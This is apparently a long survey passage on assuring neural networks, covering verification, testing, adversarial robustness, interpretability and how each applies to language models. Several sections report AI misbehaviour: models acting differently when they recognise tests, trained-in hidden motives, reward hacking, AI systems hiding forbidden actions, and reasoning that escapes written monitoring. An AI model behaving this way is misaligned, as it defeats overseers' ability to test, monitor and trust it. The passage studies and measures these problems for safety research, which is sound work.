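The best-known practical success of 2025 used one of those simpler methods. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of bad behaviour in existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers calculated an "evaluation awareness" direction by taking the difference between the model's internal values on two contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than the direction from this one pair of prompts.

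Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already concluded that the field needed better methods and a clearer idea of how to apply them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote it, so the doubts came from inside the field.

### Are networks tangled at all?

Sparse autoencoders may also be solving the wrong problem. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a circuit he helped discover that appeared to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

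Cammarata retrained the same type of image classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He also studied Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He estimates that about 90% of these responses have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

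In his view, neurons usually acquire extra meanings by starting to respond to things related to what they already detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak responses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also describes neurons as predictable and easy to summarise, but Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't independent support.

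Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide a more independent check. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its inputs look unrelated but its output is consistent, so whether it has one function or two depends partly on how "function" is defined.

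In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are encouraging, but a list of well-labelled neurons still falls well short of explaining how they work together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

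### Translating activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, the tool in the poetry experiment, skip the list of features and describe a network's internal values in words. One copy of the language model turns the values h into a text z, and a second copy tries to recover h from z alone. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

|h − reconstruction from z|²

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of what the model has read so far, then penalise large departures from that style. The summaries alone explain 30% to 40% of the variance in h, and full training raises this to between 60% and 80%. Perhaps half of the final score therefore comes from describing the input, which a person could do without looking inside the model.

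The tool's descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the paper's new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

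The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description for the poem quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them by other methods. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the tool too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every set of values it processes.

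### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models' thinking at a more abstract level than individual mechanisms.

One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also points to real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to those decisions and can't wait for a complete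 theory.

As written reasoning becomes less informative, Anthropic sees a more urgent need for white-box monitors, which inspect a model's internal values. These monitors can already reveal problems that people might miss by reading the output, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. They don't need a full explanation of the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies cheating for a higher score, and small classifiers that detect it in real time.

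Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. Its team doubted that complete explanation was achievable because sparse autoencoders kept leaving large errors, backup components obscured the results of interventions, and models increasingly worked through long chains of reasoning and tool use. The team still considers complete explanation one of several approaches worth pursuing. Cammarata's results, if they hold up, would partly remove the first obstacle but not the other two.

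The best argument for still seeking a complete explanation is that some safety claims are about what a network will never do. A partial tool can reveal a hidden motive but can't rule one out. In Anthropic's test, even with the new tool, auditors failed at least 85% of the time to find a motive that was there.

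## Where the strands meet and where they do not

Audits for hidden motives aren't the only searches that can come up empty. This can happen in every strand, and the meaning of an empty result depends on the strand:

| Strand | Question | Inputs covered | Form of the answer | If nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does a stated property hold? | Every input in a given set | A proof or a counterexample | The bounds were too loose or the time ran out, so the property may be true or false |
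| Testing | How does the network behave on these inputs? | The inputs tried | Failures, a coverage score or a bound on the failure rate | The failure rate is probably low if the tests were a random sample from use; otherwise this is weak evidence |
| Adversarial robustness | How small a change makes the network fail? | The points an attack visits in a ball | An adversarial example or a robust accuracy | The network is robust there, or the attack was too weak |
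| Interpretability | Why does the network give this answer? | The inputs on which someone checked the explanation | Scores, sets of features, circuits or descriptions | The mechanism is absent, or the method missed it |

Formal explanations are an exception in the last row because a verifier proves them for a whole set of inputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement, which makes its results hard to combine with those of the other strands.

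### Answers that cannot be exchanged

The small network is provably correct for every input within 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5), but it could still fail most of the time in use if most inputs lie outside that region. Conversely, a failure rate of one in a million gives little protection against an attacker who can search for inputs that cause a failure.

Proofs that a network is right on certain sets of inputs can bound its failure rate if we also measure the share of inputs in use that lie in those sets. If that share is q, the failure rate is at most 1 − q. A computer can check whether an input lies in one of the sets, so nobody has to label it, which makes it practical to check the millions of random inputs needed to show that a failure rate is very low. This could work for a network with only a few input variables, but for photographs q is close to zero.

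A guarantee about a network's outputs can't replace an explanation of what causes them either. Suppose we split h2 into two identical neurons, each with an output weight of −0.5 instead of −1. The output stays the same for every input, so every proof and test result still holds. Deleting h2 made the original network answer A for every input, but deleting one of the copies doesn't, so the two networks need different explanations.

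### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

An explanation can nevertheless make a proof shorter. Suppose we want to prove that the small network outputs A on a large share of the ball of radius 0.55. The derivation of the safe radius showed that the class is A whenever x2 is at least 0. This condition covers 95.45% of the ball, so we can prove that share without running the network. The true share is 95.56%, but to prove that figure we would also have to cover the case where x2 is negative and x1 is no larger than x2, which makes the proof longer.

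*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers (the architecture behind language models). Each had one layer with one attention head and had to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to into the output.

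They turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a program that calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy, together with an argument that the limit is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. These are four of the strategies:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
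|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two errors | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column measures understanding by counting the free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. More understanding went with shorter proofs, and shorter proofs usually had looser bounds.

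The bounds loosened less when the explanation was more faithful to the network. Some proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This was closer to the truth for some networks than for others, and those networks got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, the quality of this fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. That is decent evidence of a link, but the tightness of a bound is far from a precise measure of understanding.

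The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices, each with a small error, and had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Interval bounds are loose on the small network for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, this approach will have trouble with deep networks however good the explanations become.

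### What has followed

Compact proofs have helped settle a disagreement between two teams over how small networks learn to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. For permutations of five objects, they used their explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than running every input. They couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, which counts against those explanations, though a cleverer proof might have produced one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, because accurate, simple explanations score better.

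People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers. The proof treats each feature separately, so any interaction between features adds to the error. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bounds were useful for a single layer but not for the whole model.

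Another option is to accept an estimate without certainty. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They track the means, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the neurons from layer to layer. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer events. This matters because ordinary testing is weakest on rare failures. However, these networks had random weights, and training could create patterns that the approximation misses.

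Verifiers can also check explanations. At (0.5, 0.5), a circuit that consists of h1 alone, with h2 fixed at 0, gives the same output as the small network. At (0.7, 0.3), the circuit gives 1 and the network gives 0.6. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image classifiers that also match the full network closely on nearby inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs throughout a perturbation ball. They remove components from the circuit one at a time, as long as the verifier can prove that the difference stays within a set tolerance.

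Across four datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the ball. All the verified circuits did, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 16 neurons instead of 13, but took about ten minutes to find instead of 0.3 seconds. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check similar claims about small transformer circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit is stable, but warns that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

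Sparse autoencoders are a harder case because people use them to read a model's features, but they only approximate the model's internal values. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the error can get when someone replaces words with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that no internal value is off by more than 1, which is about as much as the synonyms change the model's own values. The proved limits were larger for later layers, and loose bounds aren't the only reason, because attacks also found larger errors there. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. The verifier works on one layer at a time and can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

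### Robust and fragile features

Work on adversarial examples has changed what researchers expect an explanation to look like. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a precise definition of the fragile patterns that may cause adversarial examples. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let g(x) be the strength of a feature, scaled to have an average of 0. The feature is useful if

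average of y·g(x) > 0

and robust if this remains true after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

average of [ minimum over δ of y·g(x + δ) ] > 0

The 400 weak features in the earlier example are useful but not robust, because the attacker can make their averages negative.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building new training sets. For each image in the first set, they took a training image and altered a second, unrelated image until a late layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The only useful information in the new set should then be what the robust network relies on. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust, although its training included no adversarial examples. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead,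 the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

For another training set, they picked a random class for each picture, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would choose that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures. This is hard to explain unless the small changes contain real information about the classes.

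"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" doesn't claim that predictive patterns invisible to people explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran constructed some that don't use such patterns, so a network can't learn the task from them. But if an ordinary network relies partly on these patterns, as the paper's experiments suggest, an explanation that shows only recognisable objects must leave something out. Researchers may have to change how they train a network before they can explain it accurately in terms people recognise.

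Adversarial training seems to make networks easier to interpret. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted how each pixel affects the loss and found that the maps for robust networks follow visible features much more closely. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims of this kind rest mostly on visual inspection. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients matched human perception best at an intermediate level of robustness and less well beyond it. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), most saliency methods still had trouble identifying what a robust network relied on, especially when its reasoning was complex, so the clearer maps need the same checks as any others.

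### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

The features in these experiments are patterns in the data. Superposition could also explain adversarial vulnerability through features inside the network, because features that share neurons interfere with one another. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.05 in the right direction changes the target's measured value by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

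Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making the features rarer in the data led to more superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which fits the theory. This evidence is indirect because nobody can measure superposition in a real network exactly.

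In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack from the directions of the features and compared it with the attack that PGD found. In toy networks, the two attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, while random changes scored about 0. As the feature arrangements of two networks became more alike, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. This account of why attacks transfer is much more specific than earlier theories.

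Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The small network, for example, stores two inputs along perpendicular directions in two neurons, without superposition, and still has an adversarial example at (0.5, −0.04). Cammarata's claim that modern networks are mostly untangled suggests a way to test whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, his cleaner image classifier should be noticeably harder to attack than the original.

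### Coverage guided by relevance

Testers could also use interpretability to choose which neurons to cover. DeepImportance, the 2020 method by Gerasimou and colleagues, traces each decision backwards through the network and gives every neuron a relevance score. It selects the most relevant neurons in a layer and groups the values each takes on the training data into clusters. It then measures the share of all combinations of these clusters that the tests reach. The selection is necessary because the number of combinations grows so fast that ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049.

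Counting combinations improves on measuring each neuron separately. If the clusters for each of the small network's two neurons are "zero" and "above zero", full coverage requires testing every on-off pattern, which exposes an error in the ball of radius 0.55.

Relevance scores are a riskier guide for testing. Suppose that x2 is never smaller than x1 in the training data. Then h2 is always 0 on that data and has no relevance, so a tester who follows the scores would ignore it, even though every error in the ball requires h2 to be on. Scores measured on familiar inputs can therefore miss a neuron involved in failures on unfamiliar ones. They also have the weaknesses of the attribution methods used to compute them.

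The negative results about coverage don't show whether DeepImportance works. The study by Dong and colleagues predates the method, and Harel-Canada and colleagues tested plain neuron coverage. A convincing test would compare networks retrained on the inputs DeepImportance selects with networks retrained on the same number of other failures, as Yang and colleagues did for DeepHunter.

### Verification by sampling

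Conformal prediction connects testing to verification. In a simple version for the small network, we would draw 9,230 random points from a ball and take the second-lowest value of f as a lower bound. We could then say with 99.9% confidence that f is at or above this bound on at least 99.9% of the ball. Like the earlier claim from 300 random points, this can be true of a network that isn't robust.

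Tumlin and colleagues use a more elaborate version in NNV. They train a simpler model to imitate the network, measure its errors on 9,230 samples, and widen the simpler model's set of possible outputs to allow for those errors. A property passes if the widened set contains no forbidden outputs. They tried this on three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in pictures, and all three passed in about two minutes each. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run.

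NNV reports these results as "UNSAT", the same word it uses for a proof. Tumlin and colleagues explain the difference clearly, but someone who sees only the verdict could miss it. The guarantee is a testing result, because it covers most inputs from the distribution the samples came from. If the samples are spread over a perturbation ball, the guarantee doesn't give a failure rate in use.

### Separate venues, some of the same people

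The strands differ in where researchers publish and how they measure progress. The verification contest that Ladner and colleagues describe is part of the Symposium on AI Verification, which takes place alongside a long-running conference on computer-aided verification. Many papers on coverage appear at software engineering conferences, while AI companies often publish interpretability research on their own websites. The verification contest awards tools points for determining whether properties hold, whereas RobustBench ranks networks by how well they withstand attacks.

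This doesn't show how much researchers in one strand read or cite work from the others. Some people work in several strands. Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, co-wrote the study of verified circuits. Tobias Ladner helps organise the verification contest and co-wrote the study of sparse autoencoders. Hadad and colleagues also took their network designs from earlier verification work, including the contest.

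### What falls between the strands

Neither the contest nor the leaderboard scores entries on writing a good specification, detecting unfamiliar inputs or repairing a fault. Huang and colleagues already listed repair, distribution shift and run-time monitoring among their challenges in 2020.

**Specifications for perception.** Interpretability could help specify conditions, such as rain, that are hard to define in pixels. If a direction inside a network reliably indicated rain, a specification could use it as a condition, since VNN-LIB 2.0 queries can refer to hidden neurons. But someone would have to show that the direction responds whenever it rains, and Ladner and Althoff's results suggest that many features aren't stable enough yet. Testing offers a more modest solution that also avoids defining the condition in pixels. Mozumder and colleagues use written requirements to generate test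 images that should meet the condition.

Test results can still bound the failure rate after a mild shift in the input distribution. If no kind of input becomes more than five times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate rises at most fivefold, so a tester who has shown that it is below 1% can still claim that it is below 5%. This reasoning gives no bound for kinds of input that were absent from the tests. Conformal guarantees have the same weakness. A proof about a set of inputs stays true after a shift, but the new inputs may lie outside the set.

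**Run-time monitoring.** A monitor has to recognise such inputs while the network is in use. The strands suggest several designs, and the small network has trouble with all of them at (0.6, −0.05), where it wrongly answers B:

- A monitor could raise an alarm at any on-off pattern that never occurred in training. The pattern here is the same as at (0.6, 0.4), so there may be no alarm.
- It could use the surprise score from testing. In the earlier example, this input scored slightly lower than one that the network gets right, so no threshold flags only the error.
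- It could run a verifier around each new input. The class is B everywhere within 0.04, so the verifier would confirm that the wrong answer is stable.
- It could accept only inputs within 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5), where we have proved the answer. This catches every error in the ball of radius 0.55, but it rejects 17% of the ball when only 4.4% is wrong.

Only the last design has a guarantee, but it would reject nearly every photograph. White-box monitors based on interpretability check for known kinds of misbehaviour rather than unfamiliar inputs.

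After finding a counterexample, engineers usually retrain the network on the failures, as adversarial training does on a large scale. A more targeted method solves for the smallest change to a few weights that corrects the error. In the small network, changing the output weight of h2 from −1 to −0.84 fixes the error at (0.6, −0.05). A verifier would then find another counterexample at (0.05, −0.05), where h1 is 0 and any negative weight on h2 produces class B, so further repairs to that weight will fail as long as it stays negative.

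The earlier repair, a bias of 0.1 on the first neuron, fixes the whole ball. To find it, the engineer has to understand that the errors arise where h1 is too small compared with h2. A verifier can then prove that the ball is safe, and tests elsewhere can show what else changed, such as the answer at (2, −0.03), though someone still has to supply the right answer there. Repair therefore needs at least three of the strands.

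## Whether the four strands carry over to large language models

A large language model is a deep network that continues a given text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The network then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The arithmetic up to the scores is the same kind as in an image classifier, but it is hard to write down the set of questions a model will receive or the set of acceptable answers.

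*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to adapt existing methods. It has the same lead author as the 2018 survey but different headings: falsification and evaluation (which covers benchmarks and attacks such as prompt injection), verification, run-time monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. Monitoring, one of the eleven challenges in the 2018 survey, now has its own chapter, while explanation gets only one subsection of the chapter on regulation, though it was half of the earlier definition of trustworthiness.

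Huang and colleagues expected white-box methods, which take a model's weights as input, to work badly at the scale of large language models, and recommended black-box methods instead. This has largely held up for verification but not for interpretability, where much of the recent work on circuits, autoencoders and production monitors uses the internals of language models. They also pointed out that most existing methods assume a model always gives the same output for the same input, which a language model may not do. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the randomness enters when the software picks a token, so a verifier can still prove properties of the scores the model gives to possible tokens.

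Formal explanations carry over badly to large language models. Such an explanation would be a smallest set of tokens in the prompt that determines the next token, whatever the other tokens are. For most prompts, this set would probably include nearly every token, because putting "not" in almost any position outside the set could change the next token.

### Why text does not fit in a ball

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them, because any untried text could violate the property being checked.

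A verifier can do better if the set has a compact description that it can use. Regular languages, which are sets of texts that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, have such descriptions. One example is "Are you a robot" followed by any number of question marks. No one knows how to write such a description for the set of all ways to ask whether the chatbot is human.

For images, the perturbation ball provides the compact description, and small changes to pixels usually preserve the right answer. Text has no equally good measure of distance. The number of changed words, for example, is an unreliable guide to whether the right answer stays the same. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" differ by one word but give opposite instructions, while "Are you a robot?" and "Is there a person typing this?" share almost no words, yet both call for the chatbot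 to disclose that it is a machine.

Robustness is also hard to define for a language model's output. We could treat each possible next token as a class and call a model robust if the next token stays the same for every text in a set. This definition is too strict, because "Yes, I'm an AI" and "I'm an AI system" are both good answers with different first tokens. It is also too weak, because a model that always starts with "I" might continue with "am human".

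A global Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere, doesn't solve the problem either. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* objects that such bounds measure distance between embeddings rather than between texts, and that they overestimate the possible change more with every layer. For example, if each of GPT-2's 12 blocks could at most double a distance, the combined bound would be a factor of 4,096. A strict limit would also prevent the model from attending to one word and ignoring the rest, which it needs to do to follow exact procedures. And some small edits, such as changing "with" to "without", should change a good model's answer a lot.

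### What the safeNLP proofs cover

The safeNLP benchmark from the 2026 verification contest avoids some of these problems by verifying a small classifier that works on embeddings of whole sentences. According to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, one set of sentences consists of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other set consists of medical queries, where a bad answer could cause harm.

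The developers take a sentence from the class of interest and produce variants that should have the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, a separate network, helps turn each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. The smallest box containing all these points becomes the input condition. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, and its training included PGD attacks inside the boxes.

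Suppose the small network is such a classifier and class A means "this person is asking whether I am a machine". Three variants of a question have the embeddings (0.4, 0.3), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6). The smallest box around them has x1 from 0.4 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.6. Because x2 is never negative in this box, the network provably assigns class A to every point in it.

Suppose someone phrases the question in a fourth way, and its embedding is (0.6, −0.05), just outside the box. The network answers B. If we enlarge the box to include this point, the property becomes false. A sentence with a different meaning could also have an embedding inside the box, such as (0.5, 0.4), and the proof would then guarantee that the network gets it wrong.

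Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between sentences and regions of numbers the embedding gap. They propose measuring it by generating new variants of the sentences and checking how many fall inside the verified regions. Larger regions tend to include more new variants but are harder to verify, so a high share of verified regions means little unless we also know how many real rephrasings they contain.

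The proofs also cover only the final classifier, so an error in the much larger embedding network, Sentence-BERT, can put a sentence in the wrong place in the embedding space without affecting any proof. The benchmark's developers suggest using verified classifiers to screen inputs to a larger system. Such a filter could be useful, but verifying it proves nothing about what the larger system writes.

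### Proofs about models that predict words

Some researchers verify the language model itself. They usually start with a set of embeddings around those of a given text and compute a set that contains every output the model could produce from them. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) does this with zonotopes and checks that the outputs avoid an unsafe set, aiming to certify fairness. Ladner and Althoff used the same family of methods to bound the errors of sparse autoencoders. These methods are sound but not complete.

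*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses models through to their final output. Its smaller model, BERT-tiny, has 4.4 million parameters and classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so the usual definition of robustness still applies. For its larger model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the property checked is that the most likely next token stays the same.

Calculating how all 50,257 scores respond to the input would be too much work, so the method analyses a shortlist of the strongest candidates in detail and uses a cruder bound for the rest. In one set of 50 test cases, its verdict agreed with an empirical check in 25. In the other 25, the shortlist passed but the cruder bound was too loose, so the method gave no certificate. The check found no false certificates. But the cruder bound relies on a measured constant, increased by a safety factor, so the GPT-2 results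 are strong evidence but not quite proofs.

Even a perfect version would cover only one token at a time. If the next token is provably the same for every input in the set, the verifier can add it to the text and continue, so a 100-token answer takes 100 successive proofs. If a proof fails, the next token may differ between inputs, and the verifier has to follow each possible continuation separately. With random sampling, the answer can continue in more than one way at almost every step.

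Other groups are trying to verify larger models. Ladner and colleagues list *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models, among the work behind the NeuralSAT verifier. The remaining gap is large. In 2023, Huang and colleagues already described models with more than 10 billion parameters as common, which is about 80 times the size of the GPT-2 above. Verifying larger models would also not solve the specification problem. A verifier can check that the next token stays the same, but few users care about that property.

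### Proofs that a language model writes

Language models have become very good at proving properties of software, a task that sounds similar. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases the model first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

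These proofs are about the libraries, not about Claude. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proofs. Some neural network verifiers also produce proofs that can be checked this way.

This suggests verifying what language models produce, since the models themselves are difficult to verify. The approach works where someone can state precisely what a good output is, such as a program that never crashes with a memory error. It doesn't help with medical advice or a contract summary, because no checker can tell whether those are right.

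### Benchmarks and red-teaming

Testing carries over most easily because it needs no access to the weights and no formal property. Developers mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can think of. Neither has a coverage criterion that shows when to stop. Testers could calculate neuron coverage for a language model, but the results on image classifiers give little reason to expect it to help.

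Most benchmarks rely on a list of topics instead, and such a list can easily end up with gaps. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google planned questions on 23 basic skills, such as counting objects in a picture or sorting a list. No question passed quality control for three of the skills, including calculations with dates and times, so the final version doesn't test them.

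The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic. An original was included only if at least three of four people could solve it without tools. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models, and a Google model graded the answers against reference answers.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 tries in total. On this measure the same five models averaged only 86%. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of 6, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

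C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 tries from c. With one mistake in six, this is 5/15, or one third. A single slip therefore costs a family at least two thirds of its score.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 tries correct | Expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
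| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column raises the single-try figure to the 16th power. The models do much better than this because they repeatedly get the same questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results. Asking several times and taking the majority answer helps with the mixed results, but not with questions that the model always gets wrong.

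Asking several models may not help either. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. DeepXplore's method of comparing networks can miss such shared errors.

The 86% does not measure everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the exam over-represents weak spots. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who never sends pictures would see fewer errors. People also make mistakes on these questions. They got 91% of the originals right on a single try and were not tested on 16 tries.

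The score also depends on what counts as failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which the exam counts as wrong. Counting those refusals as correct, along with a few answers cut off for length, would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Treating a refusal as a failure is reasonable for these harmless questions, but refusing could be the right answer in a test about dangerous chemicals.

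The grader may also have made errors. A model from a different company reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejected correct answers, but the review didn't cover the answers it accepted, so it doesn't show how often wrong answers passed.

### When a good score means less than it seems

A benchmark measures ability only if the model hasn't seen the answers. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate. A model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out, which testers call contamination.

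The exam's wrong answers suggest how this happens. In 8% of them, the model overlooked a detail that the examiners had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The same habit would have produced a correct answer on the original puzzle, so changing the details of a known question is a useful check for memorised answers.

Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and keep the other 432 private. Models rank almost exactly the same on the public questions as on the full set (correlation 0.97), so outsiders can get a fair idea of a model's standing. But private questions protect a benchmark only while they stay private, and testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it.

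Behavioural tests can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, which suggests that this awareness can change results substantially. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass all of them, even if there are 10,000. The usual statistical bound, which assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, will then put its failure rate below 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the true rate.

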